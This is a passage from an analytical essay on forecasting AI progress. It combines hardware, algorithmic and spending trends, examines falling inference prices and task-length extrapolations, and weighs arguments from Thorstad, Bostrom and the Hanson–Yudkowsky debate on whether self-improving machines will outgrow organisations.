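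Here $S$ is the money spent on computing, $H$ is the number of operations a dollar buys, and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in the reference year. Because the quantities multiply, their growth factors multiply too. Hernandez and Brown argued in 2020 that a good model of AI progress should include both hardware and software, since neither is small enough to ignore.

### Ten years at fixed spending

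If spending stays constant, price-performance improves by 37% a year and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Over ten years, hardware contributes a factor of 23 and software a factor of 59,049, for a combined gain of about 1.4 million. Software accounts for 78% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, so the total depends mainly on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is the rate researchers know least about.

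| Yearly software gain | Software after ten years | Software and hardware together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 (doubling every five years) | 4 | 93 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 1,300 |
| 3 for three years, then 1.5 | 461 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 59,049 | 1.4 million |
| 6 | 60 million | 1.4 billion |

The first row uses the pace that Hernandez and Brown suggested would clearly indicate a slowdown. Over a decade, raising hardware growth from 30% to 40% a year doubles the result, while raising software progress from threefold to sixfold a year multiplies it by a thousand.

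The figure of 1.4 million is hard to reconcile with the assumption of fixed spending, because part of the threefold software gain came from growing training budgets. Using the gain of about 1.5-fold a year from the experiments at constant scale gives 1,300, which is more consistent with that assumption.

A forecaster who expects threefold software gains for three more years should therefore assume that spending also keeps growing for those years. At 77% a year, the capital spending of the four largest buyers would reach about $4 trillion by the end of them. If it then grew by only 3% a year, like the world economy, spending would grow 6.8-fold over the decade. Multiplying that by the 11,000 in the table gives about 73,000.

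### Adding the errors

On a logarithmic scale the factors add, and so do their errors. With $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_A$ for the standard deviations of the ten-year hardware and software forecasts, and $\rho$ for the correlation between them, the variance of the combined forecast is

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_H^2+\sigma_A^2+2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A$$

The error formula for hardware, with 15 years of data and correlated shocks, gives a $\sigma_H$ of about 1.1. For software, if a forecaster is 95% sure that the average yearly gain will be between 1.5-fold and 6-fold, $\sigma_A$ is about 3.5.

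If the two errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is 3.7, and the 95% range around 1.4 million runs from about 1,000 to 2 billion. Perfect knowledge of future hardware would hardly narrow this range. If the correlation is 0.5, the range widens to between 370 and 5 billion. Forecasters often multiply the two low estimates and the two high ones, which amounts to assuming a correlation of 1. Here that would give a range of 155 to 12 billion.

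Growth in hardware, software and spending is probably positively correlated. Laboratories use most of their research computing for experiments, so cheaper chips let them test more ideas. Spending affects both hardware and software progress. If investors lost confidence, laboratories would run fewer experiments and smaller training runs, and chip makers would have less production experience and less money for research. Low outcomes for all three factors would therefore tend to occur together.

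Some effects work the other way. When demand outruns supply, chip makers can charge more, so spending rises while price-performance stalls. The shortage also gives engineers more reason to economise on computation. These effects probably matter more over a year or two than over a decade, because suppliers eventually build more factories.

The same gain can also be counted under more than one factor. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, splits efficiency into silicon, number formats, model design and the systems that run the model, and warns that these interact strongly. For example, switching to shorter numbers requires both a chip that supports them and software that keeps the model accurate. The 37% hardware rate is for 16-bit arithmetic, and most software estimates count operations regardless of how many bits each number uses, so the product above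 leaves out the gain from shorter numbers. A forecaster who used NVIDIA's 4-bit figures for hardware and also credited software with the savings from shorter numbers would count that gain twice.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

If a dollar buys 37% more operations each year and a fixed result needs a third as many operations as the year before, the two trends together should reduce the price of that result 4.1-fold a year.

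That prediction needs adjusting because the software rate applies to training a model, while customers pay to run one. Under the usual balance between model size and data, model size grows with the square root of training compute. A threefold saving in training compute therefore makes the model only 1.7 times cheaper to run, and the price should fall 2.4-fold a year. Developers can do better by training small models for longer or on the output of larger ones.

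| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to reach a given score, per question | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a benchmark, for models that beat earlier ones on price or score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | List prices of models on sale, per unit of text, at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |
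| Hardware and software multiplied | Prediction from the two trends | – | 2.4- to 4.1-fold |

Epoch's estimate comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that they counted how many tokens (the short pieces of text by which AI companies charge) a model used, as well as the price of each. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a doctoral-level science question with 81% accuracy fell much faster than is typical, by 725-fold in under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year.

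Prices fall fastest when a capability is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of reaching a given score fell by 66% a quarter when a model had just reached it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Those rates equal 75-fold and 4.7-fold falls a year, and the second is close to the 4.1-fold prediction. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing the idea, that the first company to offer a capability can charge extra until rivals catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes prices falling by a factor of hundreds of thousands in five years, but the measurements start in 2023, and the earlier part is an extrapolation.

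*The Price of Progress* gives somewhat slower rates. In its data, the cost of answering a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 5.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5), and the cost of solving a set of competition mathematics problems fell 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9). The study also includes a separate estimate for open-weight models, to distinguish technical progress from the effect of competition. Anyone can download and run these models, so sellers have little room for a large margin. Their costs fell about 4.6-fold a year on both tests. Correcting for cheaper hardware leaves a software gain of a little over threefold a year.

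That agrees well with the threefold estimate for training, but the agreement depends on which models are counted. The 4.6-fold rate covers only open models that beat all their predecessors on price or score. Among all open models, the cost of answering the science questions fell 1.2-fold a year, which is less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. This wider group includes models designed for other purposes, such as speed, so its rate probably understates technical progress.

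*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for AI models like those that statistical agencies use for computers. It places models on a common capability scale and estimates how the price of a given capability changed from month to month. This price, measured per token, fell by about 40% a year (1.7-fold), or by 1.4- to 2.4-fold a year under other reasonable methods. All of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, as companies hardly cut the prices of existing models. The index did not fall at all from January to July 2026.

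These estimates differ partly because Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, while the other two track only the models that offer the best value. A customer gets Epoch's rate only by switching to a cheaper model whenever one appears, and few do. But even when Zhu tracked just the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level, so the choice of models cannot be the whole explanation.

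The number of tokens per answer may explain much of the rest. A model that reaches the same score with a tenth of the text costs a tenth as much to use at the same price per token. Reasoning models can instead raise the cost, since they write long intermediate notes before they answer. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price per token for a given score fell 9- to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* gives lower figures, and attributes the difference partly to the earlier estimate's neglect of these longer answers. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but had token counts from only one point in time. He withdrew his earlier per-task result in his November revision.

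The capability scale is another source of disagreement. Zhu suspected that questions from six of his ten main benchmarks had leaked into training data. Excluding them hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it slowed the yearly fall in one version of the price index from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold. A price index depends on how far apart the models are in capability as well as on their order, and benchmarks measure those distances poorly.

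The prediction of 2.4- to 4.1-fold lies well inside the range of estimates, but that range is so wide that this is a weak test. Hardware improves 37% a year, so a 1.4-fold yearly fall in price would imply almost no software progress, while a 13-fold fall would imply that software improves more than ninefold a year. The price record therefore supports multiplying the trends but doesn't show how fast software improves.

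Meanwhile, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*, because each new record took a larger model or longer reasoning. In the paper's sample of good-value models, the odds of a correct answer to the science questions rose 3.7-fold a year, but only 2-fold when the cost of running the test stayed constant. For mathematics and programming, higher cost explained much less of the progress.

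### What a million-fold gain buys

A language model's prediction error falls much more slowly than its effective compute grows. In the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues used, the error above its floor is proportional to $C^{-\kappa}$, where $C$ is now effective compute. Lu uses an exponent $\kappa$ of 0.063. With 1.4 million times the effective compute, the error above the floor shrinks to $(1.4\times10^6)^{-0.063}$, or 41% of its starting value. Halving that error takes about 60,000 times as much effective compute, almost exactly the gain from software improving threefold every year for ten years.

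The reduction in error depends a good deal on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers, the same 1.4-million-fold gain would shrink the error to 27% of its starting value.

Prediction error is a poor guide to usefulness, however, because a small drop can separate a model that fails at a task from one that succeeds. Ho and colleagues offer two other measures. On their scale of 38 benchmarks, capability rises by 0.168 points each time the logarithm of compute rises by 1. They also fitted a relation between capability and METR's task lengths, in which each extra point makes the tasks about 40 times as long. Applying all three measures to the ten-year gains at fixed spending gives:

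| Gain in effective compute | Error above the floor falls by | Capability rises by | Tasks become longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 36% | 1.2 | 87 |
| 11,000 | 44% | 1.6 | 320 |
| 1.4 million | 59% | 2.4 | 6,400 |

For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart. The last gain is a thousand times as large as the first but adds only twice as much capability. Diminishing returns reduce both the size of the forecast and its uncertainty. The last column looks dramatic because it reverses the logarithm. It is also the least reliable column, because it extrapolates from a relation fitted to tasks that take hours or less.

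High scores do not guarantee useful work either. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's capability index.

Instead of training a better model, a company can use its effective compute to run more copies of the one it has. Tadepalli argues that copies are a poor substitute for ability, in the same way that no number of first-year students could do the work of a leading AI researcher. In his model, research consists of many tasks that all matter to the result. If AI can do a fraction $\alpha$ of them, then even unlimited copies can raise research output by a factor of at most

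$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of it on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, AI that can do half of the tasks raises output at most sixfold, and AI that can do nine tenths raises it at most 370-fold. A million-fold gain that went entirely into copies would soon run into this limit.

### Extrapolating task length

Some forecasters skip the inputs and extend the trend in results, most often METR's task lengths. This avoids combining hardware, software and spending, but the forecast then depends on which years are fitted. In January 2026 METR estimated that task lengths doubled every 196 days for models since 2019, every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024.

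| Years in the fit | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 400,000-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 250 million-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2 trillion-fold |

Starting from a ten-hour task, the slowest rate leads over a decade to tasks that would take one person about 2,000 years of full-time work. The fastest leads to tasks that would take one person 11 billion years, or everyone now employed in the world roughly three years. Over one year, the same rates give increases of 3.6-fold and 17-fold, so forecasters can check the difference fairly soon.

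The longer record averages over more chance variation, while the shorter one reflects current methods, such as training models to reason. But a fit that starts when growth sped up will always show fast growth, and two years is little data for a ten-year projection.

### Forecasts for the coming decade

Forecasts of the fastest progress assume that AI will accelerate its own development. Tadepalli estimated when this could happen with a fixed number of researchers and chips. As research accumulates, the amount of work AI does per chip (efficiency) and the share of tasks it can do (capability) must both rise fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22).

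Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations. The rate of software progress again made the largest difference. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest software progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power that laboratories need for experiments and training, so 49% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues, who measured the feedback differently, found it too weak to sustain acceleration up to mid-2026.

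A more moderate forecast extends the recent trend. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 points of capability a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that pace, the best model would reach about 4.4 points by October 2028. They call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend, and spending is one of the main drivers.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's has grown threefold a year. In an August article on Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI argued that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for leading models. That argument covers the next few years, since no company's spending can keep growing fourfold a year for a decade.

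The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his argument, which concerns reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. He argues that this training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, and the customer pays for the extra length at every use. The training is also inefficient, since about 10,000 times as much of it brings only the same benefit as letting a model write 100 times as much. At fixed spending, hardware and software gains of 4.1-fold a year would take six and a half years to supply that 10,000-fold increase.

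Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so the burden of long answers is temporary, and that Ord's figures for reinforcement learning rest on little data. The price record supports the first claim, since even two-year-old capabilities still become several times cheaper each year. Falling prices don't resolve Ord's concern about the best models, whose running costs have risen. But some of that rise comes from models finishing longer tasks, and a model that costs ten times as much to finish a task ten times as long is no more expensive relative to a person.

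The capability scale of Ho and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much progress would slow if spending stopped growing. Hardware gains of 37% a year would add about 0.05 points annually. Software would add 0.30 points at the sixfold rate they estimated, 0.18 at a threefold rate and 0.07 at a 1.5-fold rate. Total progress would be between about a fifth and two thirds of the recent 0.55 points a year.

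## Whether computers are bound to outgrow organisations

Machines that improve by large factors every decade seem certain to overtake organisations whose productivity rises by about 1% a year. People were debating whether they would well before today's AI systems existed, and much of the debate was about whether companies and states are already the superhuman minds that some people expect machines to become.

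### Organisations as minds

The LessWrong post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, along with its people. An organisation in this sense pursues goals and is often far better at reaching them than any individual. It also tries to improve its own thinking, by hiring analysts, buying computing power and paying for AI research. People who warn of a singularity, in which self-improving machines quickly leave humans far behind, expect the same behaviour from machines. Yet companies and states have improved themselves for centuries without running away, and a new machine would have to compete with all of them. (The post does not conclude that all is well. Its worry is organisations with inhuman goals.)

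Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the usual argument for danger from AI proves too much, because it would also imply that corporations are dangerous. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that the comparison should be with the United States and China, which are far more powerful than any company. This matters more for judging danger than for comparing growth, since large national economies also grow by only a few per cent a year.

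Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had already raised two objections with the post's author. He argued that no organisation is better than people at everything, and that the brains inside an organisation have to fit into skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. The post answers that a skill matters only if the organisation's goals require it, and that many organisations already own warehouses of computers.

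AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in distinguishing three ways a mind can surpass humans. It can think faster, think better, or combine many ordinary minds. Companies come close only to the third. They can design every part of a smartphone at once, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have found general relativity. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* likewise says that companies are superhuman only at work that divides well among many people. In a comment on AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, a reader objects that a company's structure might produce better thinking than its members could by just working in parallel.

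A simple calculation supports the sceptics about companies. Suppose a company asks each employee for a plan and uses the best one, and the quality of the plans is normally distributed. The best of 10 plans is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better, and the best of a million is 4.9 better. Growing from 1,000 employees to a million therefore adds only about 1.6 standard deviations. Even that gain requires employees to think independently and somebody to recognise the best plan.

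Organisations do improve the means by which they improve. In the discussion below the post, one participant mentions Eclipse, a program for writing software, whose developers use it to write better versions of Eclipse. Another replies that the loop is too weak, and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to $k$ further improvements of the same size, one improvement leads in the end to

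$$1+k+k^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}$$

of them, as long as $k$ is below 1. That makes ten in total if $k$ is 0.9, and there is no limit if $k$ is 1 or more.

But the world economy has grown exponentially for two centuries, so organisations taken together may already be above the threshold. In that case, the time each round takes matters as much as $k$. If $k$ is 1.1, growth is 1.9% a year when a round takes five years and 142-fold a year when it takes a week. The history of organisations therefore cannot rule out a runaway among machines that work much faster, though it gives no reason to expect one either.

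### The growth argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the comparison of growth rates in full. In its strongest form it would run like this:

1. Hardware and software together multiply what a fixed budget can compute by a large factor every decade.
2. Machines become more able at a steady rate as that computation grows.
3. Organisations improve much more slowly.
4. They are slow because they consist of people, so buying machines does not let them keep up.
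5. Therefore machines will overtake every organisation in ability.

Some of the best-known warnings about AI do not rely on continued growth in computing power. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) say explicitly that they do not assume Moore's law will continue, or that faster computers must think faster.

There is good evidence that computation will make large gains over the next ten years, though their size is very uncertain. At fixed spending, the middle estimates range from about 1,300-fold to 1.4 million-fold. Company productivity is a better comparison for computing per dollar than company sales, because sales measure size rather than efficiency. Computing per dollar outgrows productivity by almost as much as it outgrows sales.

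However, those two efficiencies measure different things, since a chip's performance is measured in operations and a company's productivity in the value of what it sells. By the relation that Thompson and colleagues found, the weather agency NOAA's roughly 1,200-fold gain in computing power between 1997 and 2015 would reduce the error of a three-day temperature forecast by about one degree Fahrenheit. Measured by forecast accuracy, the agency and its computers improved equally, because they produced the same forecast. Nearly all of the apparent gap between them came from measuring the computers by their operations instead of their results.

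On the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, exponential growth in effective compute raises ability by a steady number of points a year, not by a steady percentage. This may be enough for the argument, since steady gains would eventually pass an organisation whose ability stayed fixed. But nobody has placed an organisation on that scale. A benchmark can compare two models' answers to science questions, but there is no known score at which a model could run a car company. The trend therefore gives no date at which models would overtake an organisation, and it is unknown whether the scale extends that far.

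Organisations buy computers, so they receive part of the benefit when computing improves, and how much they receive depends on the share of their costs that goes to computing. Suppose this share is a constant $s$, and extra computing can partly make up for a shortage of people. If computing per dollar improves by 37% a year and nothing else improves, the organisation's output per dollar grows by a factor of $1.37^s$ each year.

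| Computing's share of costs | Yearly growth in output per dollar | Factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 1.07 |
| 50% | 17% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 33% | 17 |
| 100% | 37% | 23 |

An ordinary company gains little from cheaper computing because computers do little of its work. An organisation made up entirely of machines would improve as fast as they did. It is therefore plausible that people make organisations slow, but if so, an organisation can speed up by replacing people. Organisations with many people would then compete with those with few. A machine could outgrow its own organisation only if the people in it held the machine back, for example by insisting on approving every decision.

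Replacing people with software would remove some coordination costs. Employees forget instructions and have interests of their own, and companies spend heavily on supervising them. Copies of one AI system could start with the same knowledge and goals. Commenters on the post disagreed about how long they would stay alike. One expected copies to diverge so quickly that coordinating thousands of them would be only slightly easier than coordinating strangers.

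How far computer systems can grow depends largely on the task. Large databases split their contents among many machines and use layers of directories to find each item, so the overhead per machine grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines. Going from a thousand machines to a billion triples it. Work that consists of independent pieces can expand in this way almost without limit, but work in which each step depends on the last cannot. Adding copies of an AI agent also doesn't help much if they all think alike. If the quality of their plans has a correlation of 0.75, the best of 1,000 plans is only 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical one, half the figure for independent planners. A company of AI agents would probably coordinate more easily than a company of people, but it would still gain more from better agents than from more of them.

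### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

The argument in steps needs only steady growth. Many people who worry about machines expect the general intelligence of self-improving machines to grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that they have not supported this claim. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow.

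He begins with the burden of proof. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Such a claim starts out implausible and needs stronger evidence than fast growth in the past. For example, a well-known 1960 model fitted the growth of world population and implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but the population is about 8 billion.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A cleverer researcher may fish faster, but the remaining fish are still hard to catch. He also expects bottlenecks, because one step that resists improvement can hold back the whole process. Finally, he expects physical limits on energy, materials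 and the size of transistors. He describes the smallest transistors as only about ten atoms across, which overstates how close the size limit is.

Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computation behind it. Leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase. Anyone who thinks that intelligence grows in proportion has to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

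Thorstad then examines two philosophers' arguments for runaway growth. David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, only somewhat more capable than an average person, helped to invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when discoveries were easiest. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent but built no computers.

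Bostrom's argument is more formal. He writes

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}$$

where $I$ is a system's intelligence, $O$ is the effort that goes into improving it, and $R$, which he calls recalcitrance, is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the system does the work itself, so that $O$ rises in proportion to $I$. If $R$ is constant, growth is exponential. If $R$ falls in proportion to $1/I$, then $dI/dt$ is proportional to $I^2$, and $I$ becomes infinite at a definite date. Bostrom supports the falling $R$ with Moore's law, by supposing that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, as research on chips rose 18-fold, and that capacity is not intelligence.

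Only the objection about intelligence is serious here. Bostrom's $R$ is the effort per unit of intelligence, so it depends on the choice of unit, as in the dispute between Bloom and Guzey. If intelligence were proportional to transistor counts, $R$ would have fallen about 64,000-fold and Bostrom would be nearly right. If intelligence rose with the logarithm of transistor counts, $R$ would have risen 18-fold.

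The fishing argument also allows for acceleration, because diminishing returns slow progress only if research effort grows too slowly to offset them. In the growth equation for Moore's law, with $\lambda=1$, the figures for chips give a $\beta$ of about 0.19. If research effort $L$ rose in proportion to the technology $A$, the growth rate would be proportional to $A/A^{0.19}$, or $A^{0.81}$, so growth would keep speeding up even as ideas became harder to find. If effort rose only with the logarithm of $A$, the growth rate would eventually fall.

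Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has had to grow, so once AI could do all the research, progress would accelerate even with a fixed amount of computing power. It names two obstacles: the limited number of experiments that fixed computing power allows, and the months it takes to train each new system. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback from AI into AI research was too weak up to mid-2026 to produce such acceleration, but they measured AI that helps human researchers, while Forethought considers AI that replaces them.

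A post on Econlib (2013) argues that even if machines could improve themselves repeatedly, each gain should be smaller than the last. Even so, the total improvement could be limited or unlimited. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2, while the total of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on eventually exceeds any number.

Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that runaway growth is likely, and nobody has yet provided the clear unit of intelligence he asks for. He is less convincing when he argues that physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas are reasons to expect an early slowdown, because he does not estimate how strong either effect is. His case also does not weaken the more modest prediction that machines will overtake organisations gradually.

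### Two readings of the past

Muehlhauser replied to the post about organisations by referring its readers to a late 2008 online debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded MIRI. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machines might one day transform the world, but drew different lessons from history about how it would happen.

Hanson estimates that the human economy took about 250,000 years to double when people lived by hunting, 1,000 years under farming, and 15 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold. Another speed-up in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But in the two earlier cases, no single inventor or firm took over the world. Progress came from many small innovations, which others bought or copied.

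His closest parallel to a self-improving machine is a research group led by Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build tools that would make his team better at building tools. The tools were brilliant, but most of the benefits went to other companies years later.

Yudkowsky argues that the slow progress of companies, markets and science is weak evidence about what would happen if the brain itself improved, because all three have always relied on the same human brain. Human brains are three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and evolution produced them within several million years without any increase in selection pressure. Humans have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees, which suggests to him that improving a mind can bring very large returns.

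In an early essay he applied this to chips. If engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and machines running on those computers then take over the engineering, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and all the rest follow within another six months. The argument's weak point is that faster thinking does not speed up a factory. If half of the original two years went to building and testing, no doubling could take less than a year, and growth would settle at about twofold a year, which is still much faster than Moore's law.

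Hanson answers the example of the brain by pointing out that human brains were already about their present size long before farming began, and that growth took off only when people could accumulate and share what they learned. Yudkowsky can reply that only a brain like ours could learn so much from others. Both readings rest on few cases, since the human mind evolved once and Hanson's series contains two changes in the speed of growth.

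Recent experience with AI supports Hanson's view of how progress spreads. Several laboratories have built comparable systems, and followers have needed far less computation than the leaders to reach the same results. This experience is weaker evidence about the returns from improving a mind, because people still direct the research. On Hanson's view too, an organisation that depended on people would fall behind if machines could replace human labour, because by his figures the economy could then double several times a year. This would happen even if no single machine or company dominated.

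### The premise about remaining human work

If every growth rate in the comparison is correct and continues, any task that computers can already do will become hundreds or thousands of times cheaper within a decade, while the same task done by people will hardly become cheaper at all. Organisations will hand such tasks to machines, and those that refuse will lose business to competitors.

Computers long ago overtook even the best-organised offices of human calculators at arithmetic. By Nordhaus's measure, computing has improved at least a trillionfold since clerks worked by hand. Yet the companies that had employed those clerks mostly bought the machines and kept growing at a few per cent a year, because arithmetic was a small part of what they did.

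To overtake whole organisations, machines would also have to be able to do the work that organisations still need people for, including the parts that no benchmark measures. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* describes the common belief that machines' development would then no longer have to wait for slow humans. Growth in computing power makes that ability cheaper to pursue, but no growth rate can show that machines will achieve it. The best evidence would come from measuring, across whole jobs, how much of an organisation's work AI systems complete to an acceptable standard without help, and how quickly that share is rising.
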